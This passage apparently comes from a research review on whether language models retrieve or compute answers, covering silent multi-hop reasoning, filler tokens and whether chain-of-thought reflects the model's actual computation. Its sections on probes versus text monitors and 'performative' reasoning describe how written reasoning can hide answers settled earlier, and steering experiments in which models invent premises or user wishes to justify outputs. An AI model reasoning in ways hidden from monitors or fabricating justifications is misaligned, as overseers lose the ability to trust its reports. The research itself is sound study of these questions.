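The direction separated the two kinds of question in four families of small models, across several subjects and languages. Steering along it also changed the models' accuracy. Adding a multiple of *r* raised LLaMA3-8B's score on the reasoning questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, from 24.2% to 33.5%. Subtracting a multiple raised its score on the memory questions from 41.1% to 48.3%. Gemma2-9B gained more on the same sets, 15.5 and 12.6 points. The other gains were smaller, and two scores did not change. The researchers had to know which kind of question each one was to choose between adding and subtracting. They tuned the steering strength on separate questions.

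For MMLU-Pro, those labels came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that scored how much reasoning each question seemed to need. The direction therefore reflects how much reasoning a question appears to need, which may not match how the model being studied answers it. An arithmetic question would count as reasoning even if that model had memorised the answer.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether models remember answers or work them out. GSM8K is a popular set of school maths problems, and GSM-Symbolic contains versions of those problems with changed numbers and other details. Steering models away from reasoning lowered accuracy on the changed versions more than on the originals, and slight steering even improved accuracy on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered it from memory. Answers to the changed versions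 would be harder to remember, so two routes would explain the result better than a difference in subject would. But the changed versions may also be harder to solve, in which case any disturbance to the model might lower accuracy on them more.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested how specific and stable such a direction is in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. A single direction distinguished 200 maths problems from 200 factual questions of similar length with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 96%. Most of the separation could therefore reflect the vocabulary of maths problems rather than how the model processes them.

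Nabi then compared the model with a version that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning on maths problems. A newly fitted direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but it differed from the old one. The cosine between the two directions (1 if identical, 0 if at right angles) averaged 0.45 across the layers, with a minimum of 0.17. Anyone using such a direction to monitor or steer a model would need to find it again after each round of training. Nabi did not steer either version, so the experiment cannot show whether either direction affects how the model answers.

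### How separate are the two routes?

"Two routes" fairly describes where an answer can come from. *Reason to Rote* shows that one model can hold both a computed and a memorised answer to the same sum, and that researchers can recover the computed one. But the phrase is misleading if it suggests separate mechanisms, like the word store and the spelling rules in DRC, because addition relies on remembered digit facts and rules, and the memorised wrong answers relied on parts of a calculation.

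Du and colleagues could also remove the memories from their models and leave addition almost intact, but they could not damage the computation without weakening the memories. If large models work the same way, disabling computation would weaken memory too, so comparing accuracy with one route disabled would not reliably distinguish a race from blending or selection.

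## How much can a model work out before it writes anything?

When a model immediately answers 36 + 59, it has probably computed the sum, but a user who sees only "95" could take it for a remembered fact. An immediate answer is good evidence of retrieval only if the model could not have solved the problem without writing out steps. Researchers have looked for the limits of this silent computation mainly with arithmetic and questions that combine several facts.

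### Questions with a missing link

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it takes two remembered facts, or hops: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate result that connects the two facts. A model that immediately answers "Yoko Ono" may have identified Lennon in its activations, which would be latent computation. But many web pages mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so the model may have learned a direct link between them, called a shortcut.

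Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, measured how common this problem is. For 85% of the questions in an older set of two-hop questions about celebrities, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a public training corpus. Guessing is another shortcut. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might say "United States" simply because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

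Yang and colleagues built a set of 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. For each model, they dropped the questions it could answer with the subject's name removed, and counted only those for which it could recall both facts needed for the answer. GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the remaining questions correctly without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. On comparable questions without these controls, models' scores without written reasoning were about three times as high.

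GPT-4o's silent score was 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. The overall figure is low largely because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training texts more often present facts about a country together.

They also studied OLMo 7B, a small model whose training data is public, so they could check that it had never seen the subject and the answer together. The model learned both facts for 110 questions but answered only 13 of them correctly at any point in training. For 12 of those 13, it learned the separate facts before the two-hop answer, as one would expect if it was combining them.

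### Invented facts

To rule out existing shortcuts, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. For 450 chains, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps, so the models had examples of how to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts, and the researchers then tested the models on the two-hop questions.

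After training, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models had all learned the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without writing out the steps, all four scored at chance. The two open models gave the correct city no higher probability than a city from another chain of facts.

The order of the layers could explain some of this. If a model stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it identifies Hay too late to look up the city in the same forward pass. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half the chains would be in the right order. When the researchers trained the marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into higher ones, its answers without written steps were still close to chance.

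Silent answers did beat chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Neither result shows that a model can recall two separate facts and combine them. When the facts share a document, the model can learn to link Russ directly to Showing, and when they are in the prompt, it doesn't have to recall them.

Tests that mixed invented and real facts gave better evidence. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts linking fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala. They then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created her favourite language. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of these two-hop questions without writing anything first. No document could have linked a fictional person to the creator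 of Scala, so the model must have combined the two facts. It did this for roughly three in ten of the pairs in which it knew both facts.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents "Hay" differently when it is about to write the name than when it reads the name in a question. The first look-up would then produce something that the second cannot use. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it as input. This idea doesn't explain why the model succeeded when one of the facts was real, a result that surprised the researchers.

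*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) supports the idea with a different kind of model, the looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers more than once. Standard transformers and ordinary looped ones answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop in the form of an input token. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When trained on every token, as developers train language models, accuracy rose and then declined.

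A model trained on combined facts can also seem to reason when it is retrieving. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled 97% of the separate facts but correctly answered only about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added statements that combined two facts about some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose to as much as 76% for those people but stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else. They conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

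Larger models can work out more before they write anything, but this ability improves slowly with size. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of various designs answered one-step questions about birth years almost perfectly, but most were close to guessing on a two-step version. Only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

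### Real facts, maths and filler

The largest commercial models can work out considerably more before writing anything. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested them with a prompt designed to prevent written reasoning. The prompt contains 10 maths problems with answers but no working, followed by a new problem and an instruction to give only the number, with "no explanation, no words, no reasoning". For models that allow it, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", so the model only had to add the number.

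Some prompts added filler tokens (tokens with no useful content, such as the numbers from 1 to 300) between the problem and the answer. Greenblatt used a similar method for chains of real facts that are unlikely to appear together. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

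| Model | Questions | No filler | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three hops | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Three hops | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition maths | 45% | 51% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt marked any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

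The 907 maths problems were mostly easy ones from school competitions. For Opus 4.5, other kinds of filler worked about as well as counting. Rows of dots gave 50% accuracy, while lorem ipsum text and repeating the problem five times each gave 51%. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, counting to 100 raised accuracy from 47% to 59%. Greenblatt cautions that filler may help only with arithmetic, since even the word problems involve some arithmetic.

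### Why would dots help?

Each filler token gives the model another position at which to process the question, and later positions can use the results through attention. Filler therefore lets the model do more work in parallel. Unlike a written intermediate result, it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps, because each layer can use only the output of earlier layers, even from other positions.

The filler is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the answer. Extra positions should make little difference if the model is only recalling a stored answer, although they might give it more chances to retrieve that answer, much as extra instances do in Logan's race. To find out whether they do, researchers have to look at what the model does at those positions.

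Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied this in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon. The logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the lens still showed both numbers but not the sum, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

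Filler helped most with chains of simple equations, raising DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Recall of stored facts cannot explain this gain, because the prompt contained every value the model needed. Filler placed before the question did not help on any task, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

To check that the answer depended on the filler tokens, Brauer and colleagues replaced the activations stored there with those from another set of equations, which used the same arithmetic but had a different intermediate value. The answer consistent with the transplanted value rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible tokens. The model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases, so the filler tokens carried some of the computation but usually not enough to determine the result.

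A gain from filler is weaker evidence when nobody has examined the model's internal computation. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found that the effect of filler varied widely. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 72% to 82%, but gave GLM-5, an open Chinese model, no significant gain on either of its two tasks. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, filler improved multiplication even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. The model could not have used those positions to work on the problem, so the filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

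### Silent reasoning in human minutes

In 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compared silent computation with human effort. With their colleagues, they gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing any reasoning. For each question, they measured or estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

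P(correct) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the human time at which it succeeds half the time. It is not a sharp limit. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of three minutes would solve three-quarters of one-minute questions and a quarter of nine-minute ones.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimated many of the human times. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall. A model may remember something that a person would need several minutes to work out, so the horizon doesn't measure silent computation alone.

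OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out later in 2026, is far above this trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) finds that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for maths alone. At one doubling every 373 days, the horizon would have taken more than two years to grow from 3 minutes to 15.

Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is hard to measure because some of the benchmarks are too easy for it. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which makes the fitted curve less reliable.

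Even with a long horizon, Astra cannot silently answer every question that a person could answer in less time. In informal trials, it had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. When the question identified the inventor as the one Belgrade's airport is named after, Astra was right all 20 times. Accuracy fell to 70% when the question identified Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, and to 20% when it also identified the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace. A person who knew the facts would need perhaps two minutes. All three versions have the same answer, so a lucky guess or a general preference for that element would not explain the decline. Each added step seems to make the silent computation more likely to fail.

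Astra's looped transformer design may help with such chains, because a second loop can look up a fact in layers that the first loop has already passed. Zhang and Chen's results suggest that looping alone is not enough, but their models were much smaller and were trained on artificial data.

### Asking for an answer or forcing one

All these measurements assume that the model answered without writing out its reasoning, but models often write it out even when told not to. For *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Ariel, Hadad and colleagues told 29 open models to give only the final answer, without any working. On two sets of maths problems, 43% of the replies were long, running past 16 tokens, and about two-thirds of these contained reasoning. Even when the researchers forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies on maths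 problems were long.

The researchers compared these requested answers with forced ones. To force an answer, they wrote its opening into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens. This prevents the model from starting a derivation, rather than cutting short one it has already begun.

The choice between requesting and forcing a direct answer matters most when researchers calculate how much written reasoning helps. The gain from writing is the model's accuracy with a written derivation minus its accuracy on either requested or forced direct answers. The most accurate model in the study was Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On 398 problems from MATH-500, its gain was 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 over forced ones, because its requested answers were 13.3 points more accurate than its forced ones.

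Most of that difference came from reasoning that the model wrote without being asked, since it gave long replies to 79% of the requests. If long replies are as accurate as full derivations and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, the gain against requested answers should be about (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The smaller gain therefore understates how much Qwen4-Max relies on written reasoning.

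Of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues checked, 16 did nothing to stop models from reasoning in their direct answers. The two-hop results of Yang and colleagues are less open to this objection, because they discarded replies that spelled out the reasoning. Forcing a model to answer directly also has drawbacks. An unfamiliar opening or a sudden cut-off can lower accuracy for reasons other than the lack of written reasoning, and users can't write the start of a reply for some models. One of these is Claude Opus 4.6, which had the largest gain from filler in the tests by Baherwani and colleagues, 30 points on arithmetic, so they warn that its results may be biased.

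A model that answers without writing out any steps could still be recalling the answer from memory. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of problems this way when they came from past competitions or from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. Its success on these problems was unrelated to their difficulty, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. On the 907 less familiar problems, its success fell smoothly as the problems got harder, as expected if it was computing the answers.

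## Is the answer settled before the derivation is written?

A model that can work out an answer without writing any steps may do so even when it is allowed to write them. Telling a model to answer immediately tests what it can do without a derivation, but not whether it uses the derivation when it writes one. To test that, researchers interrupt derivations partway or look for the answer in the model's activations while it is still writing.

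### Early answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced a test called early answering, the original form of forced answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected 100 derivations per question from a 175-billion-parameter model, cut each one off after every sentence, and asked the model for an answer at each point. If the answer stopped changing after the second of five sentences, the last three made no difference to it.

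The derivation changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Changing the answer did not necessarily improve it. On LogiQA, which comes from a Chinese civil service exam, answers settled later than on any other set except AQuA, yet writing a derivation raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

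Larger models depended less on the written derivation. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. The same pattern appeared on sums of 2 to 16 numbers, and models of any given size changed fewer answers when the sums were easier. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), which repeated the measurement on three families of open models, suggests that larger models may store the knowledge contained in the derivations in their weights. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to observe how the model reached its answers.

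### Probes, forced answers and a monitor

Boppana and colleagues also examined the activations. They compared three methods for predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the opening part of each derivation.

A text monitor, here a separate model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), has the least information to work with. It reads the derivation so far and names the option the text seems to favour, or replies "N/A". It is told not to solve the question itself. Forced answering inserts text that ends the derivation and starts the answer, then compares the probabilities of the four option letters.

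The third method is a probe. Ordinary probes read the activations at a single token. Averaged over all positions in R1's derivations on MMLU-Redux, the best one matched the final answer 32% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. An attention probe, which learns which tokens matter most and combines the activations from all the text so far, matched it 88% of the time, so the information seems to be at particular tokens rather than at every one.

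A powerful probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To rule this out, the researchers trained a probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. This control is weak because random labels contain nothing that carries over to new questions. A probe trained on them should score near chance however powerful it is. Forced answering is better evidence because the model itself gives the early answer.

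To compare the methods, they defined a performativity rate. They divided each derivation into 20 equal parts, measured how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the monitor rose, and averaged the difference:

rate = | average slope of probe accuracy − average slope of monitor accuracy |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% during a derivation while the monitor's rises from 35% to 90%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, so the rate is 0.45. The answer was available almost from the start but became apparent in the text only gradually. If both accuracies rise by about the same amount, the rate is close to 0.

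| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between the two sets of questions is very large for R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the graduate-level questions is still about half its rate on the exam. The probe may be part of the reason, because the researchers trained it only on MMLU-Redux, and on GPQA-Diamond it matched just 51% of GPT-OSS's final answers. But forced answering, which needs no training, gives a similar figure.

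The rate can be low even when the text leaves out information that the probe can detect. It compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0. The monitor is also instructed to reply "N/A" when in doubt, and one more willing to guess might have detected some answers sooner.

Model size had an effect similar to the one Lanham and colleagues had found. Boppana and colleagues ran the exam questions on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the derivation. For the full R1, with 671 billion, the probe was accurate almost immediately. The three models in between, with 7 to 32 billion, gave similar results to one another. However, many of the probes for the 14-billion and 32-billion models failed to learn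 anything, possibly because the probes' training was unstable, so some of the differences between models may come from the probes.

Forced answering has its own weakness, since its accuracy fell for the same two models in the second half of the derivation. The researchers suggest that a model interrupted mid-calculation may give the answer its current step implies, even if the probe finds a different one.

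### Backtracking and stopping early

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". These phrases would be mere imitation of thought if they were equally common when the answer had long been settled. In a study by Boppana and colleagues, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout 215 of R1's 522 derivations on MMLU-Redux. Those derivations contained 2 changes of course per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 5.3 compared with 9.6.

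The paper's abstract says that changes of course occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but these figures don't support so strong a claim, since confident derivations still had about half as many. The timing was also inconsistent. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as elsewhere, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results depended on how the researchers defined a shift.

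Two of R1's derivations show the extremes. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe assigned over 90% confidence to the same option from the beginning. In the other derivation, R1 had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%, but at step 38 R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched answers. High probe confidence therefore does not always predict the model's final answer.

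If the answer is available early, a program can stop the model there. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half as many tokens. A program like this would bring the derivation closer to Logan's race, because the model otherwise keeps writing after the answer is available.

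*Drop the Act* (2026) found a similar habit on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Of the 43 solutions with the most text after the answer had settled, 31 restarted a finished derivation under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", compared with only 2 of the 72 with little such text. Solutions in the top third for the amount of such text were correct about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% in the bottom third, so the extra text is not a sign that the model was struggling.

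### When the text is necessary

Many of these early answers are to questions that the model could have answered without writing anything. To exclude these, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, kept only derivations for questions that the model got wrong without text, and only if the derivation made it much more confident. They then cut off each derivation after each sentence in turn and forced the model to answer.

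Confidence mostly jumped instead of rising gradually. In derivations by GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces the largest increase the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23% of the text, depending on the questions, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, the model often had some confidence in one or more other answers, but it rarely did afterward.

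One experiment tested whether the later text mattered by changing some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's derivations by up to 5 in either direction. The derivations were for problems from AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition.

| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison is biased towards that conclusion. The model could still read the intact first part when the later text was changed, whereas the changed first part appeared alone. The later text also has some effect, since 28% of the answers changed when half of its numbers were wrong.

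Scalena and colleagues found that where the boundary fell depended more on the model than on question difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. Question selection may explain some of the disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues excluded everything the model could answer at once, including the easy questions that made MMLU-Redux look so different from GPQA-Diamond.

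*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rougher picture from a larger survey, which used the logit lens on nine open models and seven sets of questions. At 61.9% of steps, the lens and the text agreed on whether the model had reached the correct answer. In 58% of the mismatches, the lens reading had stopped changing while the model continued to write, and replacing the text at such steps left accuracy almost unchanged. The average agreement is hard to interpret because, on MMLU-Pro, agreement was 90% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 19% for the 14-billion version and 90% for the 32-billion version. Model size cannot explain that pattern, and the measure may be sensitive to details such as how each model formats its answers.

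### The final answer or the next word?

Just before a model writes "B", its activations must contain the information needed to write it, even if the model is about to reject that option. A probe could detect this information and appear to have found a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer.

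One study used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and probed the activations of Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe for which candidate the model would mention next was right 96.6% of the time, against 23% by chance. A probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

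Exam questions gave the opposite result. An attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* decoded Qwen3-8B's final answers on MMLU more easily than the next option the model would mention. Even before the model had named any option, the probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 40 percentage points. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was following the model's choice and not just the content of the question.

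Upcoming words are therefore unlikely to explain the early answers on MMLU-Redux, though they could explain a probe's success just before an option appears. Han and colleagues could not tell why the two experiments disagree, because the task, the model and the probe all changed at once. The Python question illustrates their other point, that finding an answer a probe can read does not show when the model commits to it.

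### Before the first word

Cox and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step". The model has written nothing at that point, so the activations cannot reflect an answer from its own text. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from a few premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport was plausible.

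Their probe is a difference between average activations, like the reasoning direction of Hong and colleagues, but taken between training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no":

*w* = mean(yes) − mean(no)

A new question scores higher the more closely its activations point in the direction *w*. The AUC measures how well the scores predict the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column averages the change in accuracy across the five models.

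| Task | AUC, five models | Accuracy gained by writing |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle the answer before writing on tasks where writing helps little, and to compute it in the text where writing helps more. The averages fit this conclusion only loosely. Writing helped about as much with sport as with logic, but the early answers about sport were much easier to decode. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing, 24 points, and also had the highest AUC.

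It is also uncertain whether the probe reads a decision. When the researchers used the logit lens to convert the anachronism direction into words, they got terms such as "impossible". They accept that the probe probably detects a concept like implausibility rather than a statement that the answer is A. If a sentence describes a soldier at Iwo Jima talking into his iPhone, recognizing that this is impossible is practically the same as answering the question. In other cases, an early signal like this could predict the answer most of the time without settling it.

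A similar doubt applies to early signs of correctness. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,500 maths problems, half of them easy and half hard. After only four tokens of the derivation, a probe could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.84. But the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a probe that could tell only which half a problem came from would already reach about 0.77. The AUC was 0.77 among easy problems alone and 0.72 among hard ones, so the probe does detect more than that, but it could still be detecting finer differences in difficulty. The model could write no more than 512 tokens, so a probe could also score well by spotting problems that need a long derivation. A probe could pick up either signal before the model has settled on an answer.

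### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether *w* plays a part in producing the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and pushed the activations towards the opposite answer. At one layer, and at every token after the prompt, they replaced the activation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + *αw*

where *α* sets the strength of the push and its sign determines the direction. Any large disturbance can make a model answer at random, which would flip half the answers to yes-or-no questions. They therefore repeated the experiment with random directions of the same length at right angles to *w*. Pushing along *w* flipped more answers than this control for every model and task. The difference was greatest in the two largest models, which were better at withstanding the random pushes.

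When an answer flipped, the researchers had GPT-5-mini judge whether the derivation's premises were true and whether its conclusion followed from them.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one false premise | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In one case of confabulation, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi wrote, when steered, that he was a basketball player. Its new answer followed from this invented premise. In one case of non-entailment, the model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, but then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

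Confabulation, in which the model invents a premise that neatly supports the new answer, is hard to explain if steering simply broke the model's reasoning. Non-entailment, in which a conclusion contradicts the true premises before it, is hard to explain if steering changed the answer only by changing the text. Both were less common than hallucination, in which the premises are false and don't support the conclusion either. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, GPT-5-mini found 47 cases of confabulation, 40 of non-entailment and 108 of hallucination. Hallucination became more common as steering got stronger. When GPT-5-mini judged the same sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

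Non-entailment also has a simpler explanation. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have shifted the choice between "yes" and "no" directly, without affecting any earlier decision. Switching the push off just before the answer would show which explanation is right, but they leave this test to future work.

All five models predate reasoning models, which write long derivations. When Cox and colleagues tried one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, its early answers were harder to read on every task except anachronisms. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than the random control, even on anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on what it writes, in which case a readable early answer may have little influence on the final one.

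The steering method may also be at fault. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left GPT-OSS-20B out of their own steering experiments because it uses only part of its network for each token, which they say calls for a different technique. They had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, but they studied the decision whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, rather than the choice of an answer.

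A probe could predict this decision before the first token of the derivation, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. Its accuracy dipped about 5% of the way through the text and recovered by the end. The probe's predictions at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time. As with plausibility, however, the probe may be detecting a property of the prompt. It is often obvious whether any of the available tools suits the request, and a probe that detected only this would predict most decisions.

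At its strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play songs. Under steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume function and set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on one benchmark. In 53 of those, the model had invented facts or wishes to justify the call.

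These results show that reasoning models can be steered using a direction found before they write, but not that the written reasoning has no effect. On that benchmark, the same steering towards a tool call worked on Qwen3-4B only 29% of the time with reasoning switched off, compared with 62% when the model reasoned first. The derivation may have contributed to the effect, or it may just have given the researchers more tokens at which to steer.

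### Overturning an early answer

Cox and colleagues removed or replaced the derivation on all four tasks, not just anachronisms, using 50 correctly answered questions per model and task. To make misleading derivations, they had GPT-5 edit the model's own text as little as possible so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

| Task | Answers changed, derivation removed | Answers changed, misleading derivation |
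|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sport | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

Probes could read early answers almost perfectly for both anachronisms and social acceptability, but a misleading derivation overturned far more of the answers on anachronisms. How well a probe can read an answer is therefore a poor guide to how firmly the model will keep it. A weak probe also doesn't show that the model had no early answer. On logical deduction, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B had an AUC of only 0.69, yet the model kept all 50 of its answers when the derivation was removed.

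It matters that the edited derivations did not state an answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) studied two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The models' answers took shape step by step as they wrote. When given a finished derivation, however, the models tended to copy whatever answer it stated instead of following the steps. Replacing a derivation with one that states a wrong answer may therefore measure copying, even in a model that needs its own derivations.

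Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, made a smaller change by corrupting one step of a correct derivation. They deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. Gemma 2 9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy was highest on GSM8K (86.5%) and lowest on BIG-Bench Hard (57.9%).

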